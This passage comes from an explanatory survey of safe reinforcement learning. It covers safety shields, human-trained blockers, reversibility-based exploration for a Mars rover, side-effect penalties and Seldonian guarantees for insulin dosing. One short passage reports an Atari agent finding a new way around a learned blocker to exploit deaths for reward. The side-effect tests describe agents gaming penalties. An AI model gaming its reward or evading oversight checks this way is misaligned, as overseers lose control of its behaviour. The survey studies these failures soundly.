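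Other tasks were harder to learn safely. An agent learning to park a car had no collisions when σ was 0.0009, but it hardly improved on the baseline. When σ was 0.09, it found a shorter route close to an obstacle but averaged 78.8 collisions in 500 attempts. Safety was easier for the helicopter because good hovering keeps it far from error states, whereas the best parking route passes close to them.

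The user can therefore choose between safer and faster learning, but σ doesn't limit the number of crashes, and nobody knows how many a given σ will cause until the agent has had them. García and Fernández advise starting with a tiny σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high, which is reasonable in a simulator but not with a real helicopter.

A familiar state can also become dangerous if conditions change. When García and Fernández tripled the noise in the car's steering, the car kept hitting the wall even with σ at zero.

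### Replacing or blocking unsafe actions

Engineers can offer a stronger guarantee if they have a model of how the system behaves. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that check every action before the agent takes it, using formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. The check is a function φ(s, a), which is 1 if the method can prove that action a is safe in state s and 0 otherwise. It may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is safe and leaves the agent a safe way to continue.

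All of these methods need a model that covers everything the real system could do, including disturbances up to a stated size. The model can be much simpler than the real system. If a coffee robot takes between 0.8 and 1.2 metres to stop, a model that always allows 1.5 metres is crude but good enough for a proof. A model that allows only 1 metre would not be good enough, because the robot sometimes travels further than that before stopping.

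Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods by what happens to an unsafe action:

| Category | What happens to an unsafe action | What the method needs besides the check |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A safe action takes its place, either a random one or one from a failsafe controller | At least one safe action in every state |
| Projection | The closest safe action takes its place | A measure of distance between actions, and a model simple enough for a computer to search quickly |
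| Masking | The agent can't choose it | A large set of safe actions in every state |

Suppose the coffee robot proposes 2 metres per second in a corridor where only speeds up to 1 are safe. Replacement might make it brake, while projection would slow it to exactly 1. Projection solves this problem at every step:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat a) = 1$$

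One way to do this is to predict several steps ahead and require the system to end in a region where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. This requires equations of motion, and moving obstacles such as people make it much harder.

Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses and rescales the probabilities of the others. If the robot would have picked fast 50% of the time, medium 30% and slow 20%, and only fast is unsafe, it now picks medium 60% of the time and slow 40%. Masking is simple with three speeds because each one can be checked. With a continuous range of actions, finding the whole safe set can be very difficult.

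Krasowski and colleagues compared the three categories on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. The protected agents never violated the safety limits, whereas unprotected agents did so even after they had stopped improving. On the quadrotor, agents using replacement earned the highest average reward. Projection tended to push the agent to the edge of the safe region, which left it few safe actions at the next step. The agent performed better when it was penalised for each intervention by the safety check.

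These guarantees depend on the accuracy of the model and the sensors. One well-known method for calculating the safe states becomes infeasible with more than about four state variables, and the helicopter has twelve. Other techniques can handle more, but Krasowski and colleagues found few applications to complex systems or in the real world. Engineers also often settle for a weaker specification, which doesn't count an accident against the agent if somebody else made it unavoidable.

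### Learning from a policy that stays in a safe region

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) leave all exploration to a behaviour policy that they assume stays inside a safe region, instead of checking individual actions. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to learn a better policy from the results.

Since the agent never sees an accident, its data don't show which actions are dangerous, and ordinary Q-learning may overestimate an action that nobody has tried. Lim and colleagues therefore tie both the learning and the final policy to the behaviour policy. With a list of separate actions, the final policy is

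$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \tilde\pi_b(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here Q is the estimated value of an action, and λ sets how closely the agent sticks to the behaviour policy. Suppose the behaviour policy goes left or right with equal probability, and the estimated values are 1 for left and 2 for right. The agent will go right about 73% of the time if λ is 1, and about 52% of the time if λ is 10.

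The tilde means that Lim and colleagues mix a little random choice into the behaviour policy for this calculation, which requires every action to have a nonzero probability. The agent doesn't use this mixture to explore, so it adds no danger during training. But the mixture also makes the formula give even a forbidden action a small probability in the finished policy.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on two simple tasks, with five runs of each. In FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes in the ice, they wrote a behaviour policy that never chose an action leading to a hole. The agent learned to reach the goal more often than that policy did. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. With a behaviour policy based on a standard controller, the agent balanced the pole well and generally tilted it less than rival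 agents with similar returns. It did poorly when the actions were continuous and they had to estimate the behaviour policy from recorded safe runs.

The method relies almost entirely on the behaviour policy for safety during training. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this policy may have a small chance of entering unsafe states in practice, and that keeping it inside the safe region is trivial in some environments and hard in others.

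### Who has to know what is unsafe?

The main objection to these methods is that someone must know what is unsafe before the agent starts, and in a new or complicated environment, it might be that nobody does. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues argue in *Trial without Error* (2017) that programmers cannot write rules to recognise every dangerous action when accidents are diverse.

The objection applies less to García and Fernández, who need only one safe way of doing the task. A pilot can know how to hover without being able to list every way to crash. Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues (2018) also aim to use less knowledge in *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*. Their agent needs no safety function for the whole environment, but someone must still give it a sensor that recognises danger. The agent senses nearby fatal states and finds temporary backups as it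 goes, using estimated ranges for how it will move.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a person could supply the missing knowledge by recognising dangerous actions as they came up. They chose a catastrophe for each of three Atari games: moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a new agent play a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over.

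In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a catastrophe, while agents with no oversight had more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, the blocker cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Agents in this game can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. The first blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker did not recognise the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the new blocker allowed a twentieth as many deaths.

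Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, and the agents trained this way never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, even an agent with a blocker that had mastered the game attempted the forbidden move about once in 80 episodes. The attempts became rarer only when they turned off learning, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting the penalty. A blocker therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent keeps learning.

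The experiment answers part of the objection, since nobody had to write down what a dangerous screen looks like. But the labelling can take a very long time:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

C is the total time, $t_{\text{human}}$ the time a person needs per observation, ρ the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong, $t_{\text{human}}$ was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and $N_{\text{cat}}$ was 120, so C was about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If ρ had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. An agent that rarely attempts catastrophes can therefore be harder to protect, because the examples needed to train the blocker take longer to collect.

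Saunders and colleagues also chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Intervening that late would not work for the simulated turbine. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 0.8, damage is seven steps away but already unavoidable, so a person would have to intervene earlier, while the humming was still slight and the output excellent.

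## A Mars rover: safety as making only mistakes that can be undone

A Mars rover can roll down a slope that is too steep for it to climb back up. Instructions from Earth take over 16 minutes to arrive, and at top speed the rover could drive about 20 metres in that time, so it has to recognise such slopes by itself. Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, used this problem to test a definition of safety that lets the rover go anywhere as long as it can probably get back, without needing a list of forbidden states.

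This is the clearest formal version of error-tolerance. The rover is free to make mistakes it can reverse, since they do no lasting harm, and to learn from them. Safety is defined here as having a way back, whereas Hans and colleagues gave their turbine agent a way back to familiar states only as a means of avoiding damage.

### Exploring where some mistakes are permanent

An environment is ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. A chessboard with a single knight on it is ergodic, but a ski slope that ends in a valley without a lift is not. Moldovan and Abbeel say informally that in an ergodic environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually".

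Many exploration algorithms are proven to explore efficiently, but almost all of the proofs assume ergodicity. The R-MAX algorithm, for example, adds a bonus to any action whose results the agent doesn't yet know well. The bonus equals the largest possible reward, so it draws the agent towards unfamiliar states. In an ergodic environment, an agent that makes a bad choice loses only time, because it can come back and try something else. Most physical systems aren't ergodic. A helicopter that has crashed can't take off again to continue exploring.

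Requiring a certain return would rule out nearly every policy, because there is almost always a small chance of some disastrous run of bad luck. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a safety level δ, such as 0.98. Someone recalls the agent at a random time, and a policy is δ-safe if the agent can then get home with a probability of at least δ:

$$E_\beta\left[\sum_{s} \Pr(S_T = s \mid \pi_o, P)\ \Pr(\text{home} \mid s, \pi_r, P)\right] \ge \delta \quad \text{for some } \pi_r$$

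The agent starts at home and explores with policy $\pi_o$ until the recall at time T, when it is in state $S_T$. It then switches to a return policy, $\pi_r$. The first probability is the chance that the recall finds the agent in state s, and the second is the agent's chance of getting home from s. P stands for how the world works, which the agent doesn't know, so $E_\beta$ averages over the agent's belief β about P.

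Suppose that when the rover is recalled, there is a 70% chance it is on a plain, where it can always get home, and a 30% chance it is in a valley, where it has a 90% chance of getting home. Its overall chance of returning is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, which is enough if δ is 0.95 but not if δ is 0.98.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that some simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe states and actions isn't enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent visits a state or takes an action. If a bridge gives way on one crossing in ten, an agent has an 81% chance of getting over and back, but one that crosses all day will probably fall. It also isn't enough for a way home to exist if the agent doesn't know where it is. If the only route back is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a wrong turn can't be undone, the agent has only a 50% chance of getting home.

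Averaging over what the agent doesn't know can be just as misleading. Suppose a door is equally likely to be always open or always jammed. In an averaged model, each push works half the time, so an agent that keeps pushing will almost certainly get out. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck there for good. Moldovan and Abbeel criticise Hans and colleagues on this ground, for relying on a best estimate of how the system behaves and ignoring how uncertain that estimate is.

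### A stricter condition that a computer can check

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a navigation problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. In the navigation problem, the agent's way home has one stage for each clause and three paths through each stage, one for each part of the clause. A path is open only if its part of the clause is true. The agent considers every choice of values equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home only if at least one choice satisfies every clause. A fast general method for finding safe policies would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

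They solve an easier problem instead, with a stricter safety condition. The algorithm uses the averaged model, but it lowers the estimated chance of return whenever the agent relies on an action with uncertain results. The correction for action a in state s is

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} E_\beta\left[\min\left(0,\ P_{s,a,s'} - E_\beta[P_{s,a,s'}]\right)\right]$$

where $P_{s,a,s'}$ is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The correction is zero if the agent knows this probability for every s′, and negative otherwise. The algorithm first finds the return policy with the best corrected chance of getting home. It then finds the exploration policy with the highest expected total of rewards and bonuses that keeps the corrected chance at or above δ. The agent takes one step, updates its belief and plans again. Any policy that meets the stricter condition is δ-safe, but the agent may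 miss some safe opportunities.

One example shows how cautious the algorithm can be. An agent is considering a move east, but it could not return if an unseen square had one particular height out of five possible heights, so its true chance of returning is 80%. The correction for each attempt to return is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32. The agent needs an average of 1.25 attempts in the averaged model, so the total correction is −0.4. The algorithm therefore treats a 20% chance of getting stuck as 40%.

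### Exploring more by taking fewer risks

In the grid experiments, every square had a random height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of neighbouring squares. On grids of up to 40 × 40 squares, agents with the safety constraint explored more of the map than agents without it, which tended to jump into places they couldn't leave.

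The Martian test used real elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees. It started with a rough map based on images from orbit and measured nearby heights more accurately as it drove. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured by the entropy of its map, in 15,000 steps.

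| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |

Without a constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that required a 98% chance of return according to the averaged model did just as badly, which shows that the problem with the jammed door matters in practice. Safe exploration was impossible with δ set to 1.

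These results come from a single area, so the differences may be larger or smaller on other terrain. The rover with δ at 0.70 learned far more than the one with δ at 0.98, but few space agencies would accept a 30% chance of losing a rover. In Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, the rover's current square also becomes its new home each time it plans. A δ of 0.98 therefore limits the risk of each plan but not the total risk, which can add up over thousands of plans.

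*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later provided similar guarantees with less computation. Its agent, tested as a rover on an unknown map, starts from places known to be safe and takes only steps it can already tell are safe. The method assumes actions have no random effects.

### Good actions that nobody can undo

A rule against irreversible mistakes can also forbid useful work. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept reversibility as a rule of thumb for some robots but reject it as a general definition, because it excludes good irreversible actions along with bad ones. They credit the point to Pecka and Svoboda. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette but can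 never break an egg, however large the reward, because it must always be able to restore the starting state. Under the same rule, a robot that delivers coffee would have to stop anyone from drinking it, because drinking it can't be undone.

How much the rule forbids depends on what the designer includes in the state. The Martian rover's state is its position, so the rover can crush a rock and still return to the same state. Leaving the eggs out of an omelette-making agent's state would let it break them, but leaving out the vases in the kitchen would let it break those too.

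Krakovna and colleagues replace the rule with a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - w\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here w is a weight, and d measures how far the actual state is from a baseline state s′, such as the starting state. One way to measure this is to check whether the agent can still reach the baseline. But then every irreversible change counts the same, and an agent that has broken one vase pays no more for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which also takes account of how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

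$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\right)$$

|S| is the number of states, and R(x; y) shows how easily the agent can get from x to y, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it certainly can. (A discounted version gives lower values to longer journeys.)

Suppose a room has ten vases, each whole or broken, which makes 1,024 combinations. Breaking one vase makes half of these combinations unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 before weighting. Breaking all ten leaves only one combination reachable, and the penalty rises to 0.999. The measure penalises breaking ten vases more than breaking one, but the first vase adds about as much to the penalty as the other nine combined. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could give more weight to the states that people care about.

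The choice of baseline matters as well. In three small grid worlds, some combinations of baseline and measure led to strange behaviour:

| Test | What the agent did | Baseline and measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Took a dish off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it | Starting state, with relative reachability |
| Vase | Earned a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back to break | What would have happened if the agent had never acted, with discounted relative reachability |
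| Box | Pushed a box into a corner, where it was stuck for good | Any baseline, with a penalty only for losing access to it |

Relative reachability avoided all three problems when the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the latest step. But doing nothing isn't always harmless. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent would therefore escape the penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

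The penalty therefore answers the omelette objection, though the tests are weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight for each test using a hidden score for the behaviour they wanted, which a designer wouldn't have for a new task. They also calculated reachability between all pairs of states, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. The penalty also has the same weakness as the fine for collisions in the crowded lobby, because a large enough reward can outweigh it, whatever the harm.

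### Harm that leaves the way home open

The rule can also be too permissive. A rover could drive over another team's instrument, wreck it and return home without difficulty. Including the instrument in the state would solve this problem, but the rule would still allow harm that isn't permanent. A person scalded by the coffee robot may recover completely but would still object to being scalded. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify the actions of tool-using language models by whether someone can reverse them. They treat reversibility as separate from severity and warn that an action may do serious harm before anyone can compensate for it.

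Protecting an agent's freedom of action doesn't necessarily protect anything else. Krakovna and colleagues show this with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings. If the agent destroys something and loses one option but gains another, its empowerment may stay the same. Relative reachability counts only the loss, so it is better for detecting such damage. It would still miss a harm that doesn't change which states the agent can reach.

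Moldovan and Abbeel's method can partly address this problem because it allows other constraints. One is a limit on the probability of leaving a set of safe states, which could protect the instrument. But someone would have to define that set, and one attraction of their approach was that nobody had to. Another constraint is a time limit on the return, since a route home that takes ten years is of little use. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) makes a similar change in automated planning by counting an action as reversible only if the agent can undo its outcomes within a budget k.

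Reversibility is therefore best used as one constraint among several, because it distinguishes the mistakes an agent can recover from but does not measure the harm they cause.

### Learning which actions can be undone

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover needs a detailed belief about the terrain before it sets off. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, instead train a second policy to undo what the first has done. The forward policy learns the task, and the reset policy earns reward for returning to something like the starting state. Before each forward action, the agent estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards, written $Q_{reset}$, and takes the action only if

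$$Q_{reset}(s,a) > Q_{min}$$

If the reset policy earns 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, $Q_{reset}$ is the estimated probability of success. When this probability is too low, the reset policy takes over early. A person steps in only if the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

In a grid world, raising $Q_{min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of human resets by 78% without slowing learning. On a simulated task of pushing a puck, the agent needed half as many human resets as a standard agent and eventually earned the same reward. A simulated cheetah running along a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as the standard agent. It also earned more reward because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

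Another grid world illustrates the omelette objection. It had two equally good goals, and the reset policy kept steering the agent away from the one it couldn't leave. This did no harm because the other goal was available, but it would have been a problem if the only goal had been irreversible. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent can reset from at least one of the highest-reward states. They also acknowledge that their method treats all human resets as equally bad, though breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

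Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, estimate the chance that an agent will return to a state within K steps, and penalise actions for which this chance is low. When an action turns out much worse than expected, their program also returns the agent to its previous state. Together, these methods reduced the number of falls in a standard cliff-walking task by over 99.8%, mainly because of the rollback, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible for a physical robot after a fall.

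Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, shows that an agent can learn to recognise irreversible actions from images without anyone labelling them. A neural network turns each image into a list of 32 numbers, and the distance from x to y counts only the numbers that are larger in y:

$$d(x \to y) = \sum_i \max(y_i - x_i,\ 0)$$

The distance can therefore be short in one direction and long in the other. If an upright cup is at (2, 5) and a tipped cup at (2.5, 1), the distance from upright to tipped is 0.5, but the distance back is 4. During training, the network is given an image and has to pick, from 256 candidates, one that came later in the same episode. This shortens the distance to states that often follow and lengthens the distance to those that rarely do. Tipped cups follow upright ones in the data but never the reverse, so the distance back to upright becomes long, and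 Hu uses that distance as the measure of danger.

Hu tested this on four simulated tasks, in which an agent could tip over a cup, walk off a cliff, push a box against a wall or let a pendulum fall. Each task had 50,000 random steps of training data. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a random irreversible step as more dangerous than a random reversible one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. LeWorldModel is an earlier program that predicts the results of actions.

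| Task | Directed distance | Same training, symmetric distance | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Cliff | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Box | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Pendulum | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The middle column is the most informative, because only the distance differs. LeWorldModel is a rather weak baseline here, since an older training method scored 0.92 or more on the first three tasks, though only 0.05 on the pendulum. Hu also tested agents that looked one step ahead and had to reach goals on the far side of a cliff. With the directed distance, they reached 87% of the goals and never fell, while with LeWorldModel they reached none and fell in 64% of runs. But recognising danger wasn't always enough to avoid it. When the pendulum agent had to reach distant goals, the pole fell in 22% of trials with the directed distance and 20% with the symmetric one.

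Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, also found that a directed measure worked better than a symmetric one. Their agent estimates how long it will take to reach a goal, averaged over several imagined futures. On four navigation and reaching tasks, it succeeded 88.9% of the time with the directed measure and 61.1% with the symmetric one. Its average over nine tasks was 66.8%, the best of the ten methods compared, but it did poorly on tasks that involved handling objects.

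In one example, a direct route across ice takes 10 steps, but half the time the agent falls through and stays there until the episode ends at step 50. The direct route takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the agent prefers a 20-step detour. The method permits good irreversible actions, but it treats falling through the ice as a delay, so the agent would cross the ice if the detour took 31 steps.

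Learned measures of reversibility also need examples of failure to learn from. Hu's training data included many tipped cups and falls, and Eysenbach and colleagues admit that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been stuck in that state or a similar one. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, by contrast, starts with a map and knows how steep a slope it can climb, so it can recognise many craters as traps without driving into one.

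## An insulin pump: undesirable behaviour ruled out with high probability

People with type 1 diabetes take insulin before meals to stop their blood sugar from rising too high. Too much insulin makes it fall too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion, coma or death. No dosing policy can rule out hypoglycaemia completely, so none would meet a standard as strict as the gas turbine's. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, propose a weaker requirement. An algorithm that learns from data may return a new policy only if the data give strong evidence that the policy won't behave in a way the user has ruled out.

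The user defines the undesirable behaviour with a function g. For any solution θ that the algorithm could return, such as a dosing policy, g(θ) is positive if θ shows the behaviour and zero or negative if it doesn't. If a is the algorithm, D the data it learns from and a(D) the solution it returns, the requirement is

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where δ is the largest acceptable probability of returning a solution that shows the behaviour. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that meets such requirements Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

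A Seldonian algorithm leaves less work to the user than the usual alternatives. The user only has to recognise the undesirable behaviour when it happens, for example by scoring each record −1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't, and the algorithm's designer handles the statistics. If users penalised the behaviour instead, they would have to guess the size of the penalty, as with the chemical tank. They could also restrict the algorithm to harmless solutions, but they would have to know in advance which ones are harmless, and nobody can tell by looking at a neural network whether it will make a robot hurt people.

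### Choosing a solution and testing it

The basic Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts. In their regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues use 20% for choosing a solution and 80% for testing it.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate that should perform well and also pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on g for this candidate, which holds with probability 1 − δ.
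4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The split matters because a candidate chosen for looking good on some data usually looks better on those data than it really is.

Suppose a program examines camera images and tells the coffee robot whether a corridor is clear. The robot's owner considers an error rate above 5% undesirable, so g is the error rate minus 0.05, and sets δ at 0.1. On 1,000 test images, the candidate makes 30 mistakes, a rate of 3%. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about how the measurements are distributed within their range, gives this upper bound on the true error rate:

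$$U = \bar Z + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} = 0.03 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{2000}} \approx 0.064$$

Here $\bar Z$ is the error rate on the test images, m is the number of images, and b is the range of each measurement, which is 1 because an image counts as either 0 or 1. The true rate might be as high as 6.4%, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". If the candidate had made 120 mistakes on 4,000 images, the same 3% rate, the bound would have been 4.7% and the algorithm would have returned the candidate. With 460 images or fewer, even a candidate that made no mistakes would fail.

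For the original 1,000 images, the bound from Student's t-test, a common statistical method, is much lower, at about 3.7%. But the test assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which is usually only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. In a simulation with job applicants, an algorithm using Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 records before it returned a solution more than half the time, while one using the t-test needed about 10,000.

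An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would meet the requirement but be useless, so a good algorithm has to return solutions as often as the evidence allows. "No Solution Found" is also the right answer when the user asks for something impossible, such as meeting two definitions of fairness that no solution can satisfy together. But returning it is safe only if there is something to fall back on, as when a doctor can keep a patient on the current insulin settings. A helicopter already in the air has no such fallback, because it needs some policy to fly it.

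### Predicting grades without a specified bias

Thomas and colleagues first tested the approach on a prediction task, using records of 43,303 students at a university in Brazil. The programs had to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. The undesirable behaviour was a difference of more than 0.05 between the average prediction errors for women and men:

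$$g(\theta) = \big|E[\hat y - y \mid \text{woman}] - E[\hat y - y \mid \text{man}]\big| - 0.05$$

where ŷ is the predicted grade and y the actual one. They set δ at 0.05. In the table, a negative difference means that a program underestimated women relative to men.

| Method | Difference in average error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
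| Linear regression, bias penalty of weight 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Linear regression, bias penalty of weight 1 | −0.04 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression, bias penalty of weight 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Quasi-Seldonian regression, bias penalty of weight 1 | 0.01 |

The quasi-Seldonian programs kept the difference within the limit, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall. A penalty also worked when its weight was 1, but had almost no effect at 0.1.

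More data wouldn't necessarily remove this kind of bias. In the simulation with job applicants, the best prediction from a noisy score was closer to the overall average than the score itself, so ordinary regression underestimated the group with the higher average ability and would have done so even with unlimited data.

The grade experiment is weak evidence for the 95% guarantee, because Thomas and colleagues repeatedly trained each program on all the students but one, so the training sets were almost identical. In a second experiment, which tested the guarantee better, the programs predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Each program was trained 250 times at each of several data sizes. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian programs exceeded the limit in fewer than 5% of trials under every definition. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two other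 programs designed for fairness, often exceeded it when they had little data, even under definitions they were built for. But with little data, the Seldonian programs often returned no solution.

### Adjusting insulin doses from recorded days

For reinforcement learning, the data are records of what happened under an earlier policy, and the algorithm has to estimate how a new policy would perform without running it. It can use importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. Suppose a coffee robot made 1,000 deliveries. It crossed the lobby on 200 of them, with 20 spills, and took a quiet corridor on the other 800, with 8 spills. A new policy would cross the lobby 60% of the time instead of 20%, so each lobby delivery gets a weight of 3 and each corridor delivery a weight of 0.5. The estimated spill rate under the new policy is (20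 × 3 + 8 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 6.4%, up from 2.8% under the old one.

The weights multiply when an episode contains several choices. Ten choices with a weight of 3 each give a total weight of 59,049, so one unusual record can dominate the estimate. In the insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by making one choice a day, of two settings in a standard formula for the dose before a meal:

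$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{blood sugar} - 108}{CF} + \frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}$$

Blood sugar is measured in milligrams per decilitre, with a target of 108, and carbohydrate in grams. For a patient with a reading of 132 who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CF of 12 and a CR of 10 give a dose of 2 + 6 = 8 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 9 units.

The patient was a simulated adult in a program that US regulators accept as a substitute for animal trials of diabetes treatments. An imagined doctor had proposed a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15, and each day the pump used a random pair from this range. The return penalised both high and low blood sugar, with low readings counting twice as much as high ones equally far from the target. A separate score r′ penalised only readings below the target, and g compared the new policy θ with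 the original one, θ₀:

$$g(\theta) = E[r'(H) \mid \theta_0] - E[r'(H) \mid \theta]$$

H is the record of one day. Since r′ is more negative when blood sugar is lower, g is positive if the new policy makes low blood sugar worse.

The algorithm could narrow the doctor's range to any of 27 smaller ones, each a quarter of its size. With so few candidates, it didn't need to split the data. It tested each range on the recorded days when the settings had fallen inside it, using a rough model of the patient to correct the estimates and reduce noise. Testing many candidates increases the chance that a bad one will pass by luck, so the algorithm divided δ, which was 0.05, among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the original policy. It then chose the range with the best estimated return among those that passed. If none passed, the patient stayed on the original range.

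Over 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar. It sometimes found a better policy with one month of data, and always did with about five months. A similar algorithm without the test often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data, even though the return penalised low blood sugar, but after about 75 days it did so in fewer than 5% of trials. The test therefore helped mostly in the first two or three months, when a patient could not have known whether the new settings were good. Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern of safe results for all ten adults in the simulator, using 32 trials for each.

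Earlier methods for safe policy improvement guaranteed with high probability that a new policy would not have a lower return than the old one. This is a Seldonian requirement with only one definition of undesirable behaviour. It would not have been enough here, because a policy can improve the return by greatly reducing high blood sugar while slightly increasing low blood sugar.

### What the probability refers to

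A δ of 5% means that if many patients identical to this one each collected their own records, the algorithm would give at most about one in twenty of them a policy that increases low blood sugar on average. Only the data are random in this requirement, so any particular policy either causes such an increase or doesn't. A δ of 5% doesn't mean that the patient has a 95% chance of avoiding low blood sugar. Under the original settings, the patient's blood sugar was at or below 70 for about 1% of the time, and a policy can pass the test without eliminating these episodes.

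A second probability can appear inside g. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, the user of a program that classifies tumours rules out missing more than 0.1% of malignant ones. That 0.1% is an error budget, and δ is the chance that the algorithm returns a program that exceeds it. *SMC-ES* (2026), on control policies, states the two separately. With confidence 1 − δ, a policy breaks its safety constraints or earns less than a stated minimum in at most a fraction ε of scenarios. The paper calls ε "error tolerance", but in the terms used here it is an error budget.

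This also differs from applying criteria such as variance and CVaR to an agent's return to avoid variable outcomes. More data tighten the bound on g but don't reduce the variation between days with the pump. Conversely, a policy that gives the patient slightly too much insulin every day has predictable results and should fail the test. A user who cares about bad days could define g as a limit on CVaR, and the algorithm would then need strong evidence that the policy met that limit.

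Like Geibel and Wysotzki's measure of risk, δ does not reflect how severe a failure is. A policy that slightly increases low blood sugar counts as a failure just as much as one that puts the patient in a coma.

### What g leaves out and where the data come from

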